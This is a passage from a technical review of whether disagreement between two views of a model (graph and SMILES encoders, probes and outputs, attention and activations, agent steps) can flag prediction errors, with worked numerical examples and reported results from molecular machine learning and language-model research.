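| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.09 |

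The second and third compounds have the same combined prediction and label reliability, and only the conflict score separates them. The last compound's label is almost certainly wrong, but its conflict score is zero because both branches make the same prediction, which contradicts the label.

### Does MOLAR work on noisy labels?

For seven tasks, Wang and colleagues trained MOLAR on the noisy single-dose labels and tested it on the confirmatory ones. Very few of the training labels were "active". For the enzyme NSD2, fewer than 150 of 296,386 were.

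MOLAR's average AUROC over the seven tasks was 0.713, compared with 0.671 for the best of 16 other methods. A plain graph network of the type MOLAR uses as its graph branch averaged 0.601. The best competitor varied by task, and MOLAR beat it by 0.003 to 0.028. On the hardest task, MOLAR's AUROC of 0.579 was only slightly better than chance. MOLAR also needs some trustworthy labels, because Wang and colleagues used confirmatory measurements to choose its settings.

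In a second experiment, they flipped 30% of the training and validation labels in four standard datasets and left the test labels unchanged. MOLAR averaged 0.785, compared with 0.749 for the best competitor. Its lead on individual datasets ranged from 0.011 on HIV, which concerns antiviral activity, to 0.046 on BBBP.

In tests with 10% to 70% of labels flipped, MOLAR had the best overall results between 10% and 40%. Above 50%, most labels in a two-class task are wrong. The label-observation matrix can't represent this because it assumes the correct label is the most likely one.

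The ablations support using both views and a mild conflict penalty. Performance fell when Wang and colleagues removed either branch's evidence, the conflict penalty, or the penalty on differences between two random passes. Increasing β from a very small value generally helped, but a very large β could reduce accuracy, which they attribute to penalising useful disagreement between the graph and the text. So even a penalty restricted to opposed evidence can suppress information the model needs.

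### Wrong labels are not wrong predictions

Wang and colleagues also tested whether MOLAR's scores can identify bad labels. They took compounds with both a single-dose and a confirmatory result, and tried to predict where the two differed. Low label reliability identified these cases with an AUROC of 0.76, better than the conflict score, prediction entropy and a general measure of disagreement between graph and text. When they grouped compounds by reliability, the share with matching results rose steadily from the least to the most reliable group.

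The last row of the previous table suggests that the conflict score did worse because it compares the branches with each other, so it misses a wrong label that both branches contradict. Reliability compares the label with the branches' combined evidence.

Part of the 0.76 may also reflect how the laboratories selected compounds for retesting. On four of the seven tasks, the share of retested compounds that proved active and the share whose two results differed add up to 99–100%, as would happen if nearly all the retested compounds were first labelled "active". Reliability ranks compounds with the same label in exactly the same order as the model's predicted probability of activity. Finding the wrong labels on these tasks would then be almost the same as predicting which compounds are inactive.

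The test also concerns errors in the labels, but a laboratory using the model would want to find errors in its predictions. A conflict score that does poorly at the first task could still be useful for the second. Checking this would require comparing each test molecule's score with whether MOLAR predicted that molecule correctly.

### Flat structure and three-dimensional shape

A molecule's graph and text description usually come from the same record, but the positions of its atoms in space can add information that neither contains. In *Pre-training Graph Neural Networks on 2D and 3D Molecular Structures*, Hoang and Lee (2025) describe MVCIB, which uses a graph of atoms and bonds as its 2D view and atomic coordinates as its 3D view. They first trained it on 456,000 unlabeled molecules, then adapted it to predict particular properties.

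The unlabelled training aims to keep what the views share and discard what is specific to one of them. Its central term is

KL divergence between the views' representations − α × mutual information

MVCIB represents each view as a probability distribution and penalises the divergence between the two, averaged over both directions. It also rewards mutual information, which measures how much one representation reveals about the other. Mutual information is zero if both representations are constant, so rewarding it discourages the collapse that Becker and Hinton found when they only minimised differences.

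If the model discards everything specific to one view, it could lose the 3D information that made the second view worth adding. Additional training tasks counteract this by requiring the model to predict distances between atoms from the 2D view and bonds from the 3D view.

The table compares the full model with versions that lack one view or the shared-information objective. The first three columns give AUROC, and the last gives the error in predicting the gap between two electron energy levels, where lower is better.

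| Version | BBBP | BACE | Tox21 | Error in energy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D view only | 0.885 | 0.867 | 0.800 | 0.0066 |
| 3D view only | 0.871 | 0.847 | 0.778 | 0.0052 |
| Both, without the objective | 0.897 | 0.851 | 0.789 | 0.0095 |
| Both, full model | 0.908 | 0.874 | 0.810 | 0.0048 |

The full model, which uses both the 2D and 3D views, improved AUROC by 0.007 to 0.023 over the 2D view alone. But without the shared-information objective, the two-view model did worse than the 2D view alone on every dataset except BBBP.

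Removing the objective lowered AUROC by 0.010 to 0.023, a larger effect than the penalty had in MV-GNN. Agreement may not explain the whole effect, because the objective also rewards informative representations. Hoang and Lee split their datasets at random, so test molecules could share scaffolds with training molecules. Their results are therefore weaker evidence than MV-GNN's about predictions for unfamiliar kinds of molecules.

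### How similar are the encodings before training aligns them?

MVCIB and many other models align their views during training, so it is hard to know how much the views would have agreed anyway. *How Aligned Are Unimodal Language and Graph Encodings of Chemical Molecules?* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined encoders trained on graphs alone or language alone. The models differed markedly, including in how well they represented slight structural differences between molecules. The paper's benchmark, U2A, lets a designer measure how well a graph encoder and a language encoder match before training them together.

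*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) makes a broader comparison using small molecules from QM9, which provides both text strings and 3D coordinates. The paper measures similarity with a version of CKA that focuses on nearest neighbours. Models that take the same type of input were strongly aligned. Alignment between string models and coordinate models was weaker, but still higher than the best values for language and image models in earlier work.

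The same paper notes that a string doesn't describe the molecule's shape but contains effectively the same information as the graph. If a graph encoder and a string encoder differ, the cause is therefore more likely to be what each has learned than missing information. *UniMAP* (2023) similarly warns that models that treat SMILES as a one-dimensional sequence may fail to capture a molecule's geometry.

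Two string models may thus be a poor choice for detecting errors, since their representations are already similar. The representations of a string model and a coordinate model can differ more. But similarity scores don't show how often two models make the same mistakes. To measure that, a designer needs to test both models on molecules with known properties.

### Different strings for one molecule

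Predictions can disagree even when every input is a SMILES string, because the same molecule can be written as many valid strings. Ethanol, for example, can be CCO, OCC or C(C)O, depending on where the string starts and which branch comes first. A Transformer that processes the text may give different predictions for these strings, whereas a standard GNN gives the same prediction for all three because they describe the same graph.

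A compound can be written as several different SMILES strings, which gives a simple way to measure the uncertainty of a prediction. Maxsmi, a method published in 2021, makes a prediction from each string, averages the predictions and uses their spread to estimate confidence. It needs only one trained network, which it runs once per string. The approach resembles comparing predictions for an image and slightly altered copies of it, except that rewriting a string doesn't change the molecule.

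Suppose a model predicts the solubility of two compounds from four strings each, on a logarithmic scale:

| Compound | Predictions | Average | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.1, −2.3, −1.9, −2.1 | −2.1 | 0.14 |
| B | −0.9, −3.1, −2.6, −1.8 | −2.1 | 0.83 |

The true solubility does not depend on the spelling, so all the spread is error. For any compound,

average squared error of the predictions = squared error of their average + spread²

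The typical error of a single prediction for compound B must therefore be at least 0.83, whatever its true solubility. The spread sets no upper limit on this error. If the true solubility of compound A is −4.1, all four predictions are wrong by about 2 even though their spread is only 0.14. The spread also doesn't limit the error of the average prediction, which could be zero for compound B.

Training can weaken this signal. Researchers often train string models on several spellings of each molecule, which teaches the models to make the same prediction for every spelling. The spread between predictions can then shrink whether or not the shared prediction is correct, as it can with an explicit disagreement penalty.

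### Unfamiliar scaffolds

Errors matter most when chemists use a model to explore molecules unlike those they have already tested. If both views were trained on the same molecules, a new scaffold is missing from the training data of both, so their shared errors may increase. The following invented example shows how checking for disagreement could fail to detect these errors.

| | Familiar scaffolds | New scaffold |
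|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each view | 10% | 30% |
| Both views wrong | 1% | 20% |
| Disagreement rate | 18% | 20% |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 25% |

The disagreement rate rises by only two percentage points, while the error rate among answers on which the two views agree becomes about twenty times as high. A laboratory that monitored disagreement would have little warning of this increase in errors.

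MV-GNN's results on unfamiliar scaffolds measure accuracy, so they don't show which of these columns is closer to reality. A direct test would compare several warning scores on the same held-out scaffolds: the model's confidence, the difference between its graph and SMILES views, the spread of predictions across several SMILES strings, and the variance of an ensemble. Each score should use a similar amount of compute, and the comparison should report each score's AUROC for detecting errors and the error rate at a fixed coverage.

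An ensemble would be a necessary baseline but perhaps not a strong one, since ensembles of GNNs gained little in Vieira and colleagues' tests, which included two collections of molecules. The model's confidence could be harder to beat using the spread of its predictions across a molecule's SMILES strings, as it was using altered copies of images in Kalita and Singh's tests.

### Mirror-image molecules

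Both views miss some errors, however different their architectures. Carvone exists in two forms that have the same atoms and bonds but are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. One smells of spearmint and the other of caraway, because smell receptors respond differently to the two shapes.

SMILES can record the difference with the symbols @ and @@:

- spearmint: `CC1=CC[C@H](CC1=O)C(=C)C`
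- caraway: `CC1=CC[C@@H](CC1=O)C(=C)C`

If a dataset omits these symbols, both forms have the string `CC1=CCC(CC1=O)C(=C)C`, and a graph made from that string is also the same for both. The graph and SMILES views then each make the same prediction for the two forms. A model that has to predict which form smells of spearmint will be wrong about one of them. Any disagreement score will also be the same for both forms, so it can't identify the wrong prediction. An ensemble fails for the same reason.

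Keeping the symbols helps only if the encoders use them. MV-GNN's atom features include handedness, so both of its views can distinguish mirror images when the input records handedness. If only one view keeps this information, it might give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two forms, while the other gives 0.5 for both. The predictions then differ by 0.4 for each form, but they don't conflict, because the second view lacks the information to tell the forms apart.

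Three-dimensional coordinates should be a better source of this information. Hoang and Lee tested whether models give different representations to molecules with the same bonds but different shapes. They used 500 pairs of mirror images and 500 cis/trans pairs, in which one molecule has two groups of atoms on the same side of a double bond or ring and the other has them on opposite sides. The table gives the number of pairs that each model failed to distinguish.

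| Model | Cis/trans pairs | Mirror-image pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models with only a 2D view | 500 each | 500 each |
| GraphMVP (2D and 3D) | 112 | 500 |
| 3D-InfoMax (2D and 3D) | 106 | 129 |
| Holi-Mol (2D and 3D) | 95 | 171 |
| MVCIB (2D and 3D) | 0 | 0 |

GraphMVP failed on every mirror-image pair despite having used 3D structures in training, so adding a 3D view does not guarantee that a model can distinguish mirror images. MVCIB had a perfect score, although its 3D encoder should give exact mirror images the same representation. The encoder is an equivariant graph neural network (EGNN), which calculates its atom representations from the distances between atoms, and reflecting a molecule leaves these distances unchanged. Hoang and Lee made the second molecule of each pair by modifying the first one's 3D structure, so MVCIB may have detected other differences in the coordinates,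 such as a rotated group of atoms.

Even a laboratory measurement can miss the same differences that other views miss. In an ordinary solvent, mirror-image molecules have identical carbon-13 NMR spectra, so the spectrum branch of MoltiTox could not tell them apart either. Distinguishing them would require a view that depends on handedness, such as the direction in which a compound rotates polarised light.

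## Does the method carry over to language models?

A language model can be given the same molecule in two notations and asked the same question each time. This is its closest equivalent to the graph and SMILES branches of a toxicity model, except that both notations pass through the same weights. Yan, Chen and Cho (2025), in *Inconsistency of LLMs in molecular representations*, tested how often the two answers match. They paired SMILES strings with IUPAC names, which chemists derive from a compound's structure by international rules. For example, the molecule written CC(=O)C in SMILES has the IUPAC name propan-2-one.

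The main task was to predict the product of a chemical reaction. Yan and colleagues gave 300 reactions to general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3 Opus, and counted two answers as consistent only if they were identical. After subtracting the rate expected by chance, which is tiny when there are so many possible products, they found consistency between 0% and 1% for every model. These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

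Disagreement is too common here to be useful as a warning, because a laboratory that accepted only matching answers would have an answer for about 1% of inputs. Low accuracy explains part of the disagreement, since two wrong answers rarely coincide when thousands are possible. But o1-preview was more accurate than most of the other models without being comparably more consistent. The models also seem to have learned little about how the notations correspond. When Yan and colleagues asked o3-mini to translate between them, it was right 0.3% of the time.

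### Consistency training

Yan and colleagues then trained three smaller models, GPT-2, Mistral 7B and CodeT5, on reactions written in both notations. This raised GPT-2's consistency to 14.7%. Next, they added a disagreement penalty, the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the two notations, in both directions. A prediction here covers every possible answer string, which is too many to add up, so they estimated the divergence from M sampled answers:

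KL ≈ (1/M) Σ ln [probability of the answer given SMILES / probability given IUPAC]

The samples come from the model's predictions for the SMILES input, and the other direction works the same way with the inputs swapped. A sampled answer with a probability of 0.3 given the SMILES string and 0.03 given the IUPAC name adds ln(0.3/0.03) ≈ 2.3 to the sum.

With the penalty, the model's answers became consistent for 46 of the 300 reactions and inconsistent for 6 others, a net gain in consistency of 13 percentage points. Accuracy stayed largely unchanged. More than half of the 46 were complicated reactions, for which the model often gave the same wrong answer in both notations instead of two different wrong answers. The penalty helped more when the model had already predicted the right product from one notation and made a small mistake with the other, such as putting a carbon atom in place of a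 nitrogen.

Yan and colleagues also measured how often a model's two answers agreed on reactions it got wrong from both notations. Agreement can indicate a correct answer only if it is rarer among these reactions than overall. The penalty narrowed the gap between the two rates, so agreement became a weaker sign that an answer was right. Training GPT-2 on about twelve times as many reactions widened the gap and raised accuracy.

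The penalty had similar effects on yes-or-no properties. The table shows four examples, with the values before and after adding it.

| Task and model | Same label from both notations | Accuracy from SMILES | Accuracy from IUPAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP, GPT-2 | 83.6% → 91.5% | 83.6% → 86.2% | 81.0% → 82.0% |
| BBBP, Mistral 7B | 85.2% → 90.5% | 68.3% → 84.1% | 76.7% → 78.8% |
| SIDER, GPT-2 | 61.3% → 77.7% | 55.7% → 55.7% | 62.0% → 65.7% |
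| ClinTox, CodeT5 | 87.0% → 94.7% | 89.3% → 91.6% | 85.5% → 90.8% |

Accuracy changed by less than three points in 21 of 24 comparisons across four properties and three models. Mistral's 16-point gain on BBBP is an exception.

For solubility, a numerical property, the penalty moved the predictions from CodeT5's better view towards those from its worse one. The mean squared difference between the two predictions fell from 5.9 to 3.1. The error from IUPAC names fell from 5.4 to 3.6, but the error from SMILES strings doubled from 0.9 to 1.8. Averaging the two predictions would not have helped, because the squared error of the average rose from about 1.7 to 1.9, calculated with the same identity as for MV-GNN's two views.

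### The signals to beat

A molecule can be written in two chemical notations, but most questions come in only one form. Some models accept the same question as text, speech or an image, as in Multimodal View Training. Otherwise, the second view has to come from inside the model or from a change to the input. Any such comparison should outperform two simpler signals: the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its answer, and repeated sampling, which measures how often several generated answers to the same question match.

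For multiple-choice questions, the two are closely related. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, define the consistency of a model's answers as

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities that the model gives to the M options. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Repeated samples come from these same probabilities, so they add nothing to what the probabilities already show. With longer answers, sampling can add information, because it can reveal whether differently worded answers have the same meaning.

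A model that keeps choosing the same wrong option is consistent but inaccurate. If it assigns a probability of 0.97 to one wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88, but it answers correctly only 1% of the time. A second view would be most useful for errors like this one.

### A probe against the output

A user can ask a language model whether the statement "Surat is located in India" is true. A researcher can also apply a probe to the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing the statement. If the probe indicates "true" and the model answers "false", the two views disagree.

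Liu, Casper and colleagues examined disagreements between a language model's probes and its outputs in *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023). Earlier work had found that probes tended to be more accurate than outputs, which led some researchers to suggest that models "lie". Liu and colleagues found that probes were often more accurate because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers, not because they gave a larger share of confident, correct ones. Much of the disagreement was therefore not a conflict in the strict sense, because at least one of the two answers had little evidence behind it.

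The probe's output can also depend on how researchers label its training data. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tests this on sixteen open models, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements are true, some are false, and two further kinds are neither. Fictional statements, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, are about well-known invented worlds. Synthetic statements, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates," use made-up names that should be absent from any model's training data.

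The test had three steps:

1. Train a probe to separate true statements from all the others.
2. Move one of the two extra kinds, for example the synthetic statements, into the "true" group and train the probe again on the same activations.
3. Count how many of the probe's verdicts change.

Moving the synthetic statements changed up to 40% of verdicts, with the highest rate for word meanings, while moving the fictional ones changed at most 8.2%. Group size does not fully explain this difference, because the word-meaning data had about as many fictional statements as true ones. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' unfamiliarity with the made-up names.

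The language model did not change between the two probes, so a disagreement between probe and output could appear or vanish depending on how nonsense statements are labelled. Dies and colleagues compared probes only with each other, so the 40% does not measure how often probes disagree with the models' answers. But their result suggests training several probes with different labelling choices and taking a conflict seriously only if it appears with all of them.

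A probe must also add information beyond the model's confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a probe for correct answers reached an AUROC of only 0.59. The part of its score that confidence did not explain predicted when the model would decline to answer no better than chance (AUROC 0.51). The activations themselves still predicted declining with an AUROC of 0.77 after controlling for confidence, so they revealed more about whether the model would decline than about whether it was right.

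### Attention and activations

Probes did better in Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*. A hallucination here is output that contradicts the facts or the text the model received. The table gives the AUROC for detecting hallucinations in answers from two models with about seven billion parameters. It includes CHARM, the paper's own method.

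| Dataset and task | Token probabilities | Probe on activations (layer 24) | CHARM, attention only | CHARM, attention and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, answering from a document | 0.498 | 0.730 | 0.748 | 0.722 |
| CNN, summarising an article | 0.544 | 0.713 | 0.754 | 0.709 |
| Movies, recalling facts | 0.586 | 0.770 | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| WinoBias, resolving pronouns | 0.645 | 0.766 | 0.704 | 0.778 |
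| Math, arithmetic reasoning | 0.545 | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.808 |

The probes scored 0.12 to 0.23 higher than token probabilities, which measure the model's confidence in each piece of text it generates. Confidence is probably a weaker signal here than in multiple-choice tests because a low probability can mean only that the model could have phrased the same content differently. However, the probes were trained on labelled hallucinations from the same dataset they were tested on. A probe trained on CNN and tested on NQ reached only 0.638, and the other way round the score was 0.634.

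CHARM uses two kinds of internal information from a language model, attention scores and activations. Attention scores measure how much the model draws on each earlier token (a word or part of a word) when processing the current one. Activations are the values it computes at each token. CHARM turns an answer into a graph whose nodes are tokens, and links two tokens if one attends to the other with a score above 0.05. The links carry the attention scores, and the nodes can carry the activations. A graph neural network then estimates the probability of a hallucination, either for each token or for the whole answer.

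CHARM learns jointly from attention scores and activations and does not score conflict between them. Adding activations improved the results on WinoBias and Math, which suggests that they contain information the attention scores lack. Adding activations made the results worse on NQ and CNN, where the model's input contained the correct facts. Frasca and colleagues suspect that the GNN learned accidental patterns in the activations.

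A conflict score would need two separate detectors, one for attention and one for activations. Both would estimate whether the answer is wrong, so a difference between their estimates would not show that the language model has evidence for two answers. The score would be useful only if it identified errors that the joint model missed.

CHARM's main advantage over repeated sampling is speed. It needs only information from one answer and adds about a millisecond, whereas sampling requires the model to generate several answers.

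### Features for uncertainty and error

Activations can also be split into parts that might serve as separate views. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero, and can approximately reconstruct the activations from that list. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such lists to look for features of uncertainty and features of error in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

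They gave the models about 7,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They called the quarter of answers with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest entropy uncertain, and left out the rest. Each feature then went into one of three groups:

- Uncertainty features are more active for uncertain correct answers than for confident correct ones.
- Incorrectness features are more active for confident wrong answers than for confident correct ones.
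- Mixed features meet both conditions.

In Llama, Patel and colleagues found 700 uncertainty features, 255 incorrectness features and 102 mixed ones. If the incorrectness features reliably indicated errors, a conflict score could flag cases where they are active but the uncertainty features are not. This would target errors the model makes with high confidence, which a confidence score alone misses.

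The results do not support such a score. Classifiers trained on the incorrectness features alone were close to chance at predicting whether an answer was correct. Switching these features off one at a time changed Llama's accuracy by an average of only 0.03 percentage points. Which features count as incorrectness features also depends heavily on how the answers are divided. When Patel and colleagues divided them at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept that classification, while 90.2% of the mixed features kept theirs.

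The mixed features were the most informative. Three of them, from layer 18 of Llama's 32, predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.787. The entropy of the model's output did slightly better, at 0.805, and needs no autoencoder. But the features are available earlier, before the model has finished computing its answer.

Patel and colleagues also used the three features for selective prediction on about 7,000 new questions. The table shows the results when the model answers only if its estimated probability of being correct reaches a threshold.

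| Rule | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 61.9% |
| Threshold of 0.3 | 89.6% | 66.0% |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 64.4% | 75.9% |
| Threshold of 0.6 | 52.8% | 81.3% |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 42.8% | 86.6% |
| Model may choose "I don't know" | 91.2% | 63.7% |

The features clearly did better than letting the model choose "I don't know". A threshold on output entropy would be a harder comparison, and entropy's higher AUROC suggests that it would give similar results. The rise from 62% to 81% therefore shows that selective prediction works on these questions, but it doesn't show that internal features are better than confidence.

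Removing the mixed features carries a risk already seen with disagreement penalties. When Patel and colleagues switched off 55 of them, Llama's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.0%, but its average entropy fell from 0.824 to 0.205 nats. The lower entropy implies that the model gave its chosen answers an average probability of at least e^(−0.205) = 81%. It was therefore overconfident by at least 18 percentage points, and its confidence had probably become less useful for spotting errors.

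In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), strengthening uncertainty features turned 30 of 82 wrong answers into "I don't know" and raised the accuracy of the model's abstention decisions from 72.7% to 82.7%. But the test strengthened these features only in cases already known to be errors. A user would not know which cases those are, and strengthening the features everywhere might also suppress correct answers.

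### Remembered facts and supplied text

A language model can also receive text that contradicts what it learned in training. For example, it may have learned that one person runs a company, while a newer article in the prompt names another. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of conflict from conflicts within a model's memory and conflicts between supplied texts.

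The article and the training data are separate sources, whereas a graph and a SMILES string describe the same molecule and should lead to the same prediction. The article and the training data may describe the company at different times, so they can disagree even when the model has processed both correctly. The user has to decide which source should take priority.

Researchers usually measure this conflict by comparing the model's predictions with and without the supplied text. ADACAD, one of the earlier methods that Zhou and colleagues test, uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two. The divergence can be high without a conflict if the text provides information that the model lacked, just as two views of a molecule can diverge without conflicting.

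Some methods use the difference to make the model follow the text more closely. If α sets the strength of the correction, the score for each possible next token is

(1 + α) × score with the text − α × score without it

Suppose the log-odds of the text's answer over the remembered one are −2 without the text and 0.5 with it. With α = 1, the rule gives 2 × 0.5 − (−2) = 3, which raises the probability of the text's answer from 62% to 95%. But the rule can cause an error when there is no conflict. If the log-odds of the right answer over a wrong one are 4 without the text and 1.5 with it, the right answer is more likely in both cases, but the rule gives 2 × 1.5 − 4 = −1, which makes the wrong answer more likely.

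Zhou and colleagues therefore try to predict whether there is a conflict before applying the correction. Their classifier uses how each part of the model's attention is split between the supplied text and the words generated so far. If it predicts no conflict, the model answers normally. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on ordinary questions (TriviaQA) and on questions whose supplied text contains a substituted answer (NQ-Swap).

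| Method | TriviaQA | NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answers | 88.6% | 47.2% |
| Fixed correction | 55.8% | 56.0% |
| ADACAD | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 88.0% | 65.3% |

Predicting the conflict avoids almost all of the damage on ordinary questions. But accuracy on NQ-Swap measures how often a model's answers agree with deliberately altered text, so a high score doesn't show that the answers are true. Plain confidence and repeated sampling don't test for conflict, since a model can be equally confident when it repeats an outdated fact or a false article.

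### Same answer, different representation

Comparing answers can miss changes inside a model. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by slightly altering the images. The table shows results for one of these models, Qwen3-VL-2B. The last column compares the average shift in the model's representation of an image with the average distance between its representations of unrelated images.

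| Alteration | Answers that changed | Shift in the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the image slightly | 6.2% | 4% |
| Changing its scale | 7.9% | 5% |
| Rotating it | 12.2% | 9% |
| Adding text such as "Answer is X" | 19.2% | 78% |

For 37.6% of images, at least one alteration changed the answer. Adding text moved the representation almost as far as replacing the image with an unrelated one, but about four in five answers stayed the same. Identical answers therefore do not show that the model processed the two images the same way.

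The 78% probably overstates the effect on how the model represents the image, because it comes from the representation of a freely worded answer, which can shift just because the wording changes. Wani and colleagues base their main conclusions on other measurements, including one taken just before the model starts to answer. In that measurement, the cosine similarity to the original was 0.87 after adding text and 0.99 after moving the image, which is still a clear difference.

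A large shift does not necessarily indicate an error either. The altered image contains new text, so its representation should change. When the text named a wrong option, the model switched away from a correct answer only 10.7% of the time. In the other cases, the model kept its correct answer, but a detector that flagged large shifts could still raise an alarm.

A changed answer is a more direct warning, but a weak one. Moving the image changed 6.2% of the model's answers overall and turned 4.0% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Together with Wani and colleagues' counts, these rates imply that roughly 10% of the answers that were already wrong also changed. Changes are therefore more common when the original answer is wrong, but comparing the image with one moved copy would miss about nine out of ten errors. Kalita and Singh likewise found that altered copies of ordinary images identified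 errors less well than confidence did.

The larger Gemma-3-12B was more accurate than Gemma-3-4B on the same benchmark (53.0% against 47.0%), but its answers were less stable. At least one alteration changed its answer for 67.1% of images, compared with 47.1% for the smaller model.

### Can a model learn to predict its own errors?

An alternative to comparing two representations is to train a model to estimate whether it will answer correctly. Yax and colleagues did this with ten open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They trained a probe and a small set of added weights to predict, before the model answered, the probability it would assign to the correct option. They then tested the predictions on topics not used in training.

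Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation between the probe's estimates and accuracy was 0.73. Because both the training and the method of measuring confidence changed, part of this gain may come from using a probe instead of asking the model for a number.

Yax and colleagues then found that, for Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the estimates correlated more strongly with the consistency of the model's answers (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). The estimates were far too high for many questions on which the model consistently chose the same wrong option. They never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model's true accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

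Arithmetic gave the opposite result: the estimates correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, whereas the medical and scientific ones came from different subjects. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the estimates again followed consistency. Across all 38,581 test questions, the estimates followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data.

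On questions similar to its training data, the probe can learn from labels which kinds of question the model gets wrong, information that neither confidence nor repeated sampling provides. On unfamiliar subjects, it mostly estimates how concentrated the model's answers are, which a user can read from the output probabilities. The experiments used small models that answered without step-by-step reasoning. When a model does reason in steps, a conflict between them could provide another signal.

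Yax and colleagues suggest that errors a model makes very consistently may not be detectable from inside the model. A model can learn false claims in its training data as firmly as true ones, and both may then produce the same internal signal. In that case, a probe, a set of features and a second sample would all support the same wrong answer. Revealing the error would require evidence from outside the model, such as a reliable document, a calculation or a measurement.

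## Does it work for agents that act over many steps?

An agent is a language model that does a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or running a program, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. These results are evidence from outside the model, so they could expose an error that all its internal signals support. But working in steps also changes what a disagreement between two representations means.

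With a single question, both views start from an input that the model did not write, but an agent's input grows to include its own past actions. Suppose an agent has to refund order 4417 but looks up order 4471 by mistake. Its history then fills with details about the wrong order. Two probes, or two samples of the next action, will probably agree on refunding 4471 because both start from that history. The views are most likely to disagree at the step where the mistake happens, and the disagreement may then disappear.

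Many steps also have no single correct answer. An agent repairing a program could reasonably start by reading the failing test or by searching the code. If two representations correspond to different actions, neither is necessarily wrong. A mistake may also do no harm if the agent corrects it later. This makes it hard to label individual steps as right or wrong, either to train a probe or to check whether disagreement predicts errors.

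### How false alarms accumulate

A threshold that works for single questions can be useless on a long run, because every step is another chance of a false alarm. If each step has a false alarm rate r and the alarms are independent, the share of faultless n-step runs with at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| False alarm rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
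| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.026% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 5% |

A detector with a 1% false alarm rate per step will raise at least one alarm in 87% of 200-step runs that contain no errors. To limit this to 5% of runs, the detector could raise only about one false alarm in 3,900 steps, and a threshold that strict would also miss many real errors.

In practice, alarms tend to cluster, because an unusual file that triggers one alarm stays in the agent's history and may trigger more. At a false alarm rate of 1% per step, faultless 200-step runs still average two false alarms each, but clustering concentrates them in fewer runs. In the extreme case, where a run triggers an alarm at every step or at none, only 1% of faultless runs have false alarms. A designer therefore needs to measure the false alarm rate on whole runs.

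One remedy is to combine the step scores into one score per run and set the threshold on held-out faultless runs, which works regardless of how the alarms cluster. But averaging can hide a single bad step. For example, 199 steps with a score of 0.05 and one with 0.90 average only 0.054. Using the maximum instead keeps the bad step's score, but the maximum tends to rise with the length of the run, so long faultless runs look more suspicious than short ones.

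Combining confidence across steps raises similar problems. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the goal as estimating uncertainty over the whole run and discusses taking the product or the minimum of the step probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains why the product can be wrong even if every step's confidence is calibrated. With 99% confidence at each of 200 steps, the product is 13%. If a correct early step makes later steps more likely to be correct, the true probability of a faultless run is higher than that. Overconfidence at individual steps makes the product too high.

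Another remedy is to check only consequential actions, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. If a 200-step run has five of these, a 1% false alarm rate per check would wrongly flag about 5% of faultless runs. However, both views may contain the same earlier mistake by then, as in the refund example. A better check there would be to compare the order number in the refund with the one in the customer's original request, which the agent's mistake did not change.

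### Conflict in the input and in the model's state

Models that reason at length before answering face part of the same problem, since each step depends on the text they have already written. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied three models that reason about images and text but do not use tools. They call a conflict objective when two sources support incompatible facts, as when a picture shows a blue banana but the model has learned that bananas are yellow. They call a conflict effective when the model relies on incompatible facts at a particular step of its reasoning.

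Each input in the benchmark contained one objective conflict between two of three sources: the image, the text, and the model's learned knowledge. Across more than 7,500 responses, an effective conflict appeared in 78% to 90% of responses, depending on the model, but in only 4% to 7% of tokens. Another language model identified the effective conflicts from the written responses, so the labels are only indirect evidence about the tested model's internal state.

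Tang and colleagues trained probes to detect effective conflicts from the activations at each token. One probe correctly recognised 88.7% of tokens without a conflict but missed 46.6% of those with one. If 5% of tokens involve a conflict, only one in five of this probe's alarms would be right.

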